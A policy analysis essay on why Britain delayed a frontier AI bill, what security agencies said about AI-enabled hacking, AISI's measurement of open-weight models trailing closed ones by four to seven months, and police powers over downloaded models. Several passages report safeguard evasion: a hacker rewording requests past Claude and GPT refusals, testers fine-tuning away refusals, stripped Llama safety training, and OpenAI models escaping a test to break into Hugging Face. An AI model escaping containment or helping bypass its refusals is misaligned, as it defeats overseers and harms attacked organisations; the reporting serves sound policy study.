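Officials were still working on a bill. Labour planned to introduce a short one within months of taking office, by about the end of 2024, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025). The Guardian reported that after Donald Trump won the American election in November, ministers decided to wait and align with his administration because they worried that any regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They still said in public that a law was coming, and in January 2025 they promised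 to consult on it.

A short wait was defensible. In September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written with academic co-authors, suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. By then ministers would know who had won the US presidential election and could still influence the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, due that April. But the government had still not introduced a bill when the summit ended.

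### The bill gets bigger

In May 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Commons that AI and copyright belonged in a separate "comprehensive" bill. A newspaper reported that by early June the delay to the frontier AI bill had grown to at least a year.

Ministers were then deadlocked with the House of Lords over a separate data bill, under which AI companies could train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the artists campaigning against it. A government source said of the future AI bill, "we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright". This gave ministers something to offer the peers, but it also meant that a rule for a handful of AI developers would have to wait for a settlement with the music, film and publishing industries.

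Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, when City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported mounting criticism of the unmet pledge. Later that month, the government had still not announced the bill's scope, contents or consultation date, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

Under the June plan, the next opportunity for an AI bill was the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, but it did not contain one. The Society for Computers and Law's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes mentions of AI elsewhere in the programme. A Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test products, including AI products, in real conditions under supervision, and ministers promoted AI's potential in healthcare alongside an NHS bill. These measures are meant to help people use AI, and none places requirements on the companies that develop the most powerful models.

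### What Burnham's ministers have said

Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026), and Andy Burnham's government came under pressure to legislate almost immediately. On 8 September the MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers would not back the bill but left room for narrower measures on national security. The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

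On 23 September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But he later said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build such a system and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

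John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is much weaker than a ban. Copyright law also does little about models trained elsewhere. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. Narayan's argument therefore doesn't apply to the models that matter most here, which companies train abroad and people in Britain download.

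When senior MPs asked Burnham about a dedicated AI bill on 30 November, he gave a different reason for the delay, saying that countries should first agree on common principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to secure that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but he set no timetable for a British law. If he waits for the agreement, a bill before 2028 looks unlikely.

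Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Burnham, who had postponed the bill, and rejected its central provision, at least as something for Britain to do alone. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

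In early December 2026 the government had no commitment to pass an Act of Parliament on frontier models. The closest legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had sought to amend in October to deal with some AI risks.

### What the short bill was meant to do

The government never published a draft. What is known comes from press reports and from what ministers said, and it amounts to four proposals:

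- Companies would have to hand over their models for testing by AISI. This was The Guardian's account, in which the bill focused on large language models.
- The voluntary safety commitments that companies had already made would become binding. The Tony Blair Institute took this from media reports in 2024.
- AISI would become an arm's-length body, which means that ministers would fund it but not run it from day to day. This came from the same reports.
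- Frontier laboratories would have to release their safety data. Kyle said this himself, in a remark quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

The bill's other details have to be inferred. "Hand over" presumably meant before release, since AISI prefers to test models then. Companies might have had to supply the weights, or only private access to the model. None of these accounts mentions a power for AISI or a minister to stop a release, or an exemption for open weights. A bill focused on language models would probably have left out the specialised protein-design tools that worried officials in 2023.

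It is also unclear which companies the bill would have covered. The Tony Blair Institute set out the options at the time. The EU used a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training, and the United States used 10^26, ten times as many. A Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. These are all rough proxies for danger, because training gets cheaper and a small model built for a harmful purpose could fall below any of them. The institute preferred a combined threshold that officials could update, and advised against writing a number into the Act.

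### A worked example

Suppose a London company has trained a frontier model and wants to publish the weights next month. It has signed the 2024 Seoul commitments and set its own limits on severe risk.

| Step | Present law | The short bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company needs permission to copy protected works and must obey data protection law. It need not tell the government about the model. | Probably the same (inference) |
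| Assessing the risks | Voluntary, under the Seoul commitments | Compulsory, if the bill made those commitments binding |
| Testing by AISI | The company can refuse | The company must hand over the model |
| AISI finds a dangerous ability | AISI can advise the company and warn ministers. The company can carry on. | Unclear. The company might have to hold back a model that exceeded its own limits (inference). |
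| Publication | The company posts the weights | Lawful after testing, unless those limits prevented it (inference) |
| Somebody misuses the model | The company has no specific duty to report serious AI incidents | No such duty reported |

The company's position would have changed most at the third step. Suppose the model refuses to help with hacking, but the refusals disappear after AISI's testers train it a little further, as anyone with the weights could. The model then breaks into a simulated hospital network. The bill would have entitled AISI to find this out, which under present law it can do only if the company agrees to the test.

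The timing of the test matters a lot for this company because it cannot recall the weights once they are released. If a duty to test "promptly" produced a result a week after launch, for example, it would still be of some use for a closed model but of very little use for an open one.

Publishing weights weakens one common objection to compulsory testing. Companies worry that if they give governments deep access to a model, secrets could leak or other countries could demand the same access. The Tony Blair Institute took this concern seriously. But a company that plans to publish its weights in a month loses little by giving them to AISI first. It might still want to keep its training data and methods private.

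At the fourth step, the outcome depends on who sets the limits. If the bill had only made the Seoul commitments binding, the company could have chosen generous limits and published anyway. *Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. Three separate entries are the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models, the lack of powers to stop a deployment, and weak safeguards for "irreversible release". The bill as reported would have filled the first of these gaps but might not have filled the other two.

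### The same company, abroad

A frontier developer is much more likely to be in California or Hangzhou than in the UK. Under present UK law, its location makes no difference, because even a developer based in the UK has no duty to test its models.

Under the bill, the answer would have depended on how far the duty reached and whether anyone could enforce it. Parliament can pass laws about what foreign companies do, but a regulator needs some hold over them, such as a British office, British customers or government contracts. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This works reasonably well against a closed model because the developer must comply or stop serving British customers, though Reynolds fears it would stop.

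The duty works badly against a developer that gives its weights away. A foreign company with a closed model has to leave the British market to escape it, but one that publishes its weights may sell nothing in Britain, in which case it can ignore the duty and post the model on an American website.

The Tony Blair Institute wrote in 2024 that restricting a model only in Britain does little for safety, that fines have limited effect on companies, and that Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide without help from other countries. It suggested that the government might instead withhold British resources, such as public contracts or the health data in UK Biobank. This would put real pressure on a company that wanted them.

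### Arguments for a narrow law

The Tony Blair Institute still favoured a law if it was modest and came with a wider plan for regulating AI. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to its paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. The institute argued that the limited risks of 2024's models did not justify heavy restrictions, but that the government needed to learn how to assess much better models before they arrived. A narrow bill would place duties on well-funded developers but not on small ones.

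It applied the same reasoning to open models. It wrote that their effect so far had been positive and that anyone who wanted to restrict them should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Getting that evidence requires knowing more about what the models can do. This is a good argument for compulsory testing, because even a minister who expects open models to stay safe and does not want to restrict them should want to see the results.

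The institute wanted AISI to be independent but not a regulator, so that companies would keep trusting it. Ministers could impose any penalties in the meantime, using AISI's evidence. The institute cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body that was supposed to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more worried about emergencies. In September 2025 it warned that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Gevao's summary, it wanted the AI bill to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

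For open models, emergency powers are a poor substitute for testing before release. An order to one company could shut off a dangerous closed service, but it would do little about weights already in circulation.

By mid-2026 the argument had become less hypothetical. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the company had decided for itself which organisations could use it. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that elected governments should have a say in such decisions, and compared AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers. He also thought regulating the models could reduce red tape, because the government could ask a few developers to make their models resist misuse instead of asking thousands of businesses that use the models and have no means of doing it.

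His most interesting argument is that companies may become less willing to share their models with AISI as the models become more dangerous. AISI's testing is currently free and useful to companies. But if AISI tells a company about a serious new danger and the company releases the model anyway, somebody suing it for negligence could later use that warning as evidence. Nobody has shown that companies are becoming less willing to share for this reason, but it is a plausible way for a voluntary system to work well for years and then fail when it is most needed.

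By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed a call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", organised by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence. They were backing a general statement rather than a draft law. One of them argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal and that AISI was well placed to be the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute had advised against giving AISI that job, and Ritchie wants a separate regulator. If the government introduced a bill, its supporters would soon disagree about what it should contain.

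### Arguments for waiting

The main reason ministers now give for the delay is the fear of losing access to AI models. Reynolds described the danger as taking a legal step and finding that Britain had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reported that officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and it did so without any legal power.

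But that access is less secure than it sounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the American government to "retain" it. Ritchie adds that Washington cut non-Americans off from Anthropic's Fable model after its release, though no British law had provoked this. To protect AISI's relationships, he would strictly limit what it could share with a regulator, as Britain already does in financial services. That answers the officials' worry fairly well but not Reynolds's, since a company that dislikes the law itself could still decide that Britain isn't worth the trouble.

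The evidence on how much regulation deters companies is thin. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the EU. She blamed regulatory friction. Yet Britain had no frontier AI law, and the EU, which has a large one, was only four points higher. The figures also cover the timing of product launches, whereas ministers in 2025 were reportedly worried about attracting AI companies. The Tony Blair Institute thought well-designed rules could speed up the use of AI by increasing public trust, though that is also hard to demonstrate.

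In 2024, Joe Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, so a British bill could have aligned with American policy. After Trump revoked the order, aligning with Washington became an argument for having no bill. Even the Tony Blair Institute conceded that the absence of comparable American rules was a reason to regulate how people use AI and not, for now, the models themselves. Ritchie replies that a country with its own law has more to offer in a negotiation and better evidence of what works. Burnham prefers to negotiate first, which makes the timing of a British law depend partly on the American and Chinese governments.

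Some people would delay legislation because the technology is changing so fast that any rule will soon be out of date. The usual answer is to pass a short Act containing the basic duties and leave thresholds and test methods to regulations that ministers can update. The Tony Blair Institute recommended roughly this, using Britain's law on self-driving vehicles as a model. The drawback is that MPs vote for broad powers without knowing how ministers will use them, which was Smith's complaint about the October amendment to the cyber bill. Waiting has not made the problem easier, because the models are far more capable than in 2024 and there is still no agreed way to decide which of them the law should cover.

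The government also says that existing regulators can handle much of the oversight of AI, and it stressed their role in its 20 November reply to the human rights committee. They are well placed to deal with a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool. But Sunak's officials found in 2024 that this approach leaves a gap when the danger lies in the underlying model, and that gap remains. The medicines regulator, for example, can do little about a criminal who downloads a model.

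Reynolds's point about jurisdiction is harder to answer. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his argument that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, which limits what a British law can achieve. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two strong open models in AISI's cyber comparison, are Chinese. A British duty to test would be easier to enforce against companies like Google and Anthropic, which have offices in the UK and already let AISI test their models, than against companies that release open weights, which nobody can recall.

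## Where did the security agencies' concerns go?

While ministers put off the frontier AI bill, security officials talked about AI more often and with more alarm. They mostly told British organisations to defend themselves better. They seldom mentioned open models, and in their main public statements they did not ask for limits on what companies may release.

### Two forecasts about hacking

The NCSC has published two formal assessments of how AI will help hackers. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), looked two years ahead and judged that AI would almost certainly (95–100%) increase the number of cyber attacks and make them more damaging. It expected AI to help attackers most with deception. An attacker who writes poor English could now produce a convincing email from a bank, steal a password and use it to get ransomware into a company's network. The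 report expected that finding new flaws in software would still depend on human experts. Its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, which it said needed watching for.

The agencies wrote about "publicly available" models without distinguishing open-weight models from closed ones that anyone can subscribe to. They said these models already saved attackers the trouble of building their own. They saw a realistic possibility (40–50%) that expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

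The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared in May 2025, three months after AISI changed its name. By then the analysts were more worried about software flaws than about scam emails. When a company announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. The time between announcement and attack had shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. If defences did not keep up, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

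This time the analysts did mention open models. They were almost certain that most hacking groups, lacking the resources of a major state, would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. They also judged it "likely" (55–75%) that releasing capable open-source models makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to build similar models and specialised hacking tools, but they didn't say which side would gain more.

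The NCSC asked organisations to keep their security up to date, including on their own AI systems. It also criticised companies that might rush a model to market with weak security that attackers could exploit. It said nothing about holding back a model because of what the model could do.

One forecast already looks doubtful. The analysts thought it unlikely (25–35%) that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027. In April 2026 The Record reported AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos could attack at least small targets by itself. That falls short of an advanced attack on a well-defended network, but the report came less than a year after the forecast.

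### What the agency heads said

In 2024 the heads of the agencies usually treated AI as one threat among many. In *CYBERUK 2024*, her speech at the government's annual cyber security conference that May, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler (2024) named AI safety as a subject on which Britain should work with China, and said it mattered that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, a preview of the first major speech by its new head, Richard Horne, mentions criminals who use AI to launch more attacks.

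Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, spoke mostly about terrorists, Russia, Iran and China in his speech of 16 October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. But he also said MI5 needed to examine what might go wrong in future with "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025). He said he was not predicting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

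McCallum, the head of MI5, also described more familiar misuse, such as would-be terrorists using AI to produce propaganda, research weapons and scout targets. He did not ask for new powers over AI companies. According to the House of Lords Library, his remarks prompted a question for debate in the Lords in January 2026 about how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable".

The tone became more urgent after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In an interview with Sky News, Horne called such models "warning shots" and told organisations to act with "10 times urgency". Yet he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, reasoning that the models were exposing more weaknesses and had not produced new kinds of attack (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). In a blog post that month, he argued that their ability to find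 flaws could ultimately be good for security, because software owners could find the flaws first.

Keast-Butler returned to the subject on 27 May in a lecture at Bletchley Park. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) carries the full text. She said frontier AI was rapidly exposing faults in technology that people rely on every day, and called AI "an unstoppable force". She wanted cyber security to become ten times more urgent. Horne had used the same multiple, so the two had presumably agreed on the message.

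In June, Horne gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May. It also gives a new forecast that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across that infrastructure on a large scale.

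On 22 June, Horne and his counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned company boards that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They described their advice as urgent but not new.

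| Date | Who | How far ahead | Open models | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | To 2025 | Not named; the assessment refers to "publicly available" models | More work on how far AI can help defenders |
| May 2025 | NCSC | To 2027 | Named, as a likely help to both attackers and defenders | Better basic security, including for AI systems |
| October 2025 | McCallum | No date | Not mentioned | No new law or power over AI |
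| May 2026 | Keast-Butler, in the text from ThePrint | No date | Not mentioned | Immediate action by businesses on cyber security |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Months | Not mentioned | Fewer exposed systems, faster repairs, replacement of old technology, tighter access controls and tested emergency plans |

Two broader national security documents also announced no controls on publishing model weights. The National Security Strategy of June 2025 made Britain's own technological strength a main aim and included AI among the technologies to support. The following month, officials placed AI in an analysis of "chronic" risks, separate from the main risk register of sudden emergencies. Some of the coordination happens out of public view. The House of Lords Library describes a Central AI Risk Function, set up inside DSIT in autumn 2023, which works with AISI to reduce the likelihood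 and impact of AI risks.

There is no public evidence that security officials objected within government to how ministers handled open models. Nobody is known to have resigned over it, and no dissenting advice has leaked. This doesn't show that everyone agreed or that some privately objected, because intelligence officials advise ministers in private. McCallum said of policy on China that the choices were "for government, informed by expert security advice".

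### Testing, research, advice and policing

Much of the concern about open models went into AISI's testing, which the public could not see. AISI ran internal cyber tests on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the same months in which ministers launched the Action Plan and accepted Meta's money for the open-source fellowship. Ministers said almost nothing about what open models could do to computer networks while officials were still measuring it. The public learned about the tests in July 2026, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

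Testing of closed models continued too. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that early access to Mythos and Fable, given to few other organisations, had helped identify risks before either model came out.

The agencies' concerns also went to the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, announced it at a NATO cyber conference in London in November 2024, with £8.22 million of government money. GCHQ, the NCSC and AISI are partners, along with the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Its researchers study how AI affects national security, including how hostile states might use AI in attacks and how to protect AI systems. The initial funding was only about an eighth of AISI's budget for 2025/26, and the laboratory has no power over which models companies publish.

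The largest effort went into advice. In early 2025, the NCSC and DSIT produced a voluntary code of practice to help organisations build and run AI systems securely, and it was to form the basis of an international standard. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister invited companies to sign a public pledge to make cyber security a board responsibility, join an NCSC warning service and demand certified security from their suppliers. The minister promised a full National Cyber Action Plan for that summer, but it had not appeared by the start of December.

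Officials also followed some of their own advice. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search the government's public code for unknown flaws, with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. The government encourages departments to publish new code, which attackers with capable models can also search, so the teams aimed to find the flaws first. In her Bletchley lecture, Keast-Butler described a more ambitious blueprint for a national system in which AI agents would defend networks at machine speed.

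The remaining work went to the police and the Home Office, partly through AISI's criminal misuse team. In February 2025 the Home Office announced an offence of possessing, making or distributing AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. This was the closest thing to a ban on a kind of downloadable model. The offence depends on what the tool was designed to do, so it poses little legal risk to developers of powerful general-purpose models. But it shows that ministers were willing to criminalise possession of certain AI software on a private computer when its purpose was clear and the harm was undisputed.

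### From release to readiness

In 2023 DSIT advised companies to try a reversible release before an irreversible one. In February 2024 ministers were asking which model capabilities might justify controls on publishing weights. Both approaches assumed that somebody could still stop a dangerous model from getting out. By 2026 officials were giving advice that did not depend on that assumption.

The clearest example is a joint NCSC and AISI blog post from March 2026. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces it as an account of how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond to them. According to the notes in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, the post warned that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards entirely. It told defenders to assume that "at least some attackers already have access to capable AI tools".

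The NCSC hadn't changed its position, at least in public. DSIT and the Government Office for Science wrote the 2023 passages on open release, while the NCSC gave defensive advice in both of its assessments. After the July 2024 election, ministers stopped publicly raising the question of open release, and most of the officials still discussing the threat worked on defending against it. They start by assuming that attackers will get good tools. This probably explains much of the apparent shift, even if nobody decided that open release was safe.

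There are good reasons to concentrate on defence. A patched hospital network is safer from every attacker, whether they use a Chinese open-weight model, a stolen American one or no AI at all. Britain can also repair its own networks without anyone else's permission.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further. He read the Five Eyes statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from criminals, and called the attempt "an unwinnable battle". He thought policy should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos on a desktop computer. This was his own interpretation, as the agencies wrote that AI lowers barriers for attackers but did not mention open models or say that limiting access was futile.

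Uren's best evidence is about closed models. A young hacker in Addis Ababa had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus flagged nine. When that happened, he reworded the request. A model can't easily distinguish an attacker from a legitimate security tester if both ask the same technical question. Uren believed the hacker could by then have achieved the same degree of automation with Qwen 3.6, an open model, running on his own machine.

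This weakens the case for worrying about open weights in ordinary hacking, because closed models, which were supposed to be safer, were not very safe. It is weaker evidence about the most capable models, such as Mythos, because Anthropic could withhold Mythos from the hacker, which it had not done with Opus 4.5.

Readiness also works better against some dangers than others. A software company can fix a flaw faster than anyone can protect a population against a new pathogen, although screening DNA orders helps, and better passwords do nothing for a person whose face appears in an abusive image. Relying on defence also means that thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms have to pay for better security, while the developer whose model increased the threat pays nothing. Preparing for strong open models is compatible with trying to delay them, since a delay gives defenders more time.

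AISI came closest to putting the two together in its July 2026 analysis, where it wrote that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This is at least as strong as anything British officials wrote about open release in 2023, and AISI was writing about models that were already very good at hacking. It also listed real benefits of open weights, including for its own research. It called for balancing the risk against these benefits and suggested reducing the risk through training, safeguards, auditing and access. It did not propose a ban or name a capability that should keep a model from being published.

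### Four to seven months

The same analysis gives the best public estimate of how quickly open models catch up with closed ones at hacking. AISI looked for the earlier closed models that each open model matched and counted the months between their releases. It published results for two open models, chosen as candidates for the best at hacking when they came out.

In the first kind of test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 problems, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. The easiest suited someone with some technical background, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

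The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to work through 32 steps on its own, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

These results produced the headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking at the time, so V4-Pro's gap on that test must have been longer than seven months.

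AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than individual problems. It couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The simulated networks had no human defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

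We can be less sure that the gap has narrowed than of its size, because outsiders cannot check the unpublished 2025 tests and the 2026 figure comes from two models. Other estimates of the gap are in the same range. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind in general ability. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official there, said open models might be only five to seven months behind leading systems, and Figueiredo (2026) reported his warning that they could soon match Mythos at hacking.

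Mythos was released in April 2026, so AISI's gap would put an open equivalent between August and November. AISI warned against relying on this kind of calculation. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had measured, and its results do not show whether open developers can match such jumps as quickly as they matched smaller ones.

During the gap, defenders can use good tools that still have their safeguards. A hospital trust that started using Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to look for weaknesses in its network would have had about four months before GLM-5.2 gave similar skills to anyone, with no company monitoring their use. That is enough time to install security updates, remove old accounts and disconnect machines that don't need to be online, but not nearly enough to replace ageing scanners and building controls that no longer receive updates. The NCSC expects attackers to concentrate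 on technology like that by 2028.

Many defenders have even less time. The period starts when a closed model comes out, but Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. A hospital outside that group can't use the model to check its own systems, though it benefits when its software suppliers find and repair flaws, provided it installs the repairs. AISI did not publish its comparison until July, after the period for February's abilities had ended.

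Low prices also help attackers. At the developers' advertised rates, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable than Opus at these attacks, but an attacker looking for poorly defended targets could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Its safeguards were not much of an obstacle either, because AISI's testers could respond to a refusal by asking again.

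### What can the police do about a downloaded model?

In September 2026, George Balston argued in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply when criminals use these models, and do so before such use becomes routine. Those powers come largely from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs when police and intelligence agencies may intercept communications, obtain records from telecoms companies and hack into devices.

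Balston conceded that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT for investment, romance and police-impersonation fraud. He argued that police and policymakers should build relationships, guidance and skills while they still have time.

(He also cited the NCSC's 2025 assessment in support, a little loosely. The NCSC did expect hacking tools to reach more people, but it said open models would help defenders too.)

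How hard an investigation would be depends on where the model runs. A criminal who wants full control can run it on his own equipment. Balston estimated that the hardware for a leading open model of July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. A large fraud gang could afford that, but most teenagers could not. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Palisade Research stripped the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, for less than a dollar.

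The cheaper way to use a large model is to pay a hosting company that already runs it, which makes AISI's low prices per attempt possible. A host can add a separate filter that checks each question and answer, and that works even if the model's own refusals have been removed. But nothing forces hosts to do this, and a criminal blocked by one can try another. Balston looked at the published documents of five prominent hosts and found no sign that any of them applied such a filter to everything.

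Hosting companies could still help the police, since they have customers, payments and possibly records of what customers asked. But it may be unclear whether a law written for phone and internet companies covers a business that answers prompts, and the host may be abroad or renting its machines. When the model runs on the suspect's own equipment, there may be no company to ask. Investigators would first need to know about the suspect, then seize the equipment or hack into it.

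Clearer powers would also put privacy at risk, because people tell AI models about their health, marriages and legal troubles. A rule that made it easy for police to collect prompts would affect far more lawful users than criminals. Some of those users choose an open model because no company can read what they type. Parliament could clarify the law by granting access to prompts and setting strict limits on it. Hosting companies would then at least know what they had to keep and when they could refuse to hand it over.

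## Did the growth agenda survive the AI incidents of 2026?

Most of the growth policies survived. From April 2026, ministers kept adding safety measures alongside them. By the end of November, Andy Burnham was warning MPs about AI in stronger terms than Rishi Sunak had used before the Bletchley summit. Very little of what ministers added deals with open-weight models.

The change began with Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and the government first responded publicly with a letter to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They said new models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business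 leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the letter to AISI's finding that models such as Mythos were substantially more capable. Kendall and Jarvis addressed the companies that might be attacked, not Anthropic. Some weeks later, according to Ritchie, the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event.

The King's Speech in May still contained no frontier AI bill. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

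Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment that week, Cavanaugh and Singer thought Burnham's difficulty would be balancing domestic priorities against growing geopolitical tension, and within two months he faced a fairly clear case of it.

### Could AISI still get the models?

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons on 9 September, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

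Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, but he worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that his warning and others prompted Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, to write to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a treaty on superintelligence.

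The problem got worse on 25 September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Critics had been describing this weakness of voluntary testing since 2024, and it appeared at the two companies that had probably cooperated with AISI most.

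Access had improved by 12 October, when Narayan said that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models. He credited work with leading developers and with the US government. His mention of the US government suggests that the companies were not alone in deciding who got access, and Washington had already shown that it could cut foreigners off from an American model. Narayan did not say which models AISI had, or whether it had received them before their release.

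The dispute matters for open models too, even though AISI can test those without permission once they are public. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so testing a new closed model gives officials some idea of what anyone will be able to download by the following spring or summer. If AISI loses early access to closed models, it also loses part of its warning about open ones.

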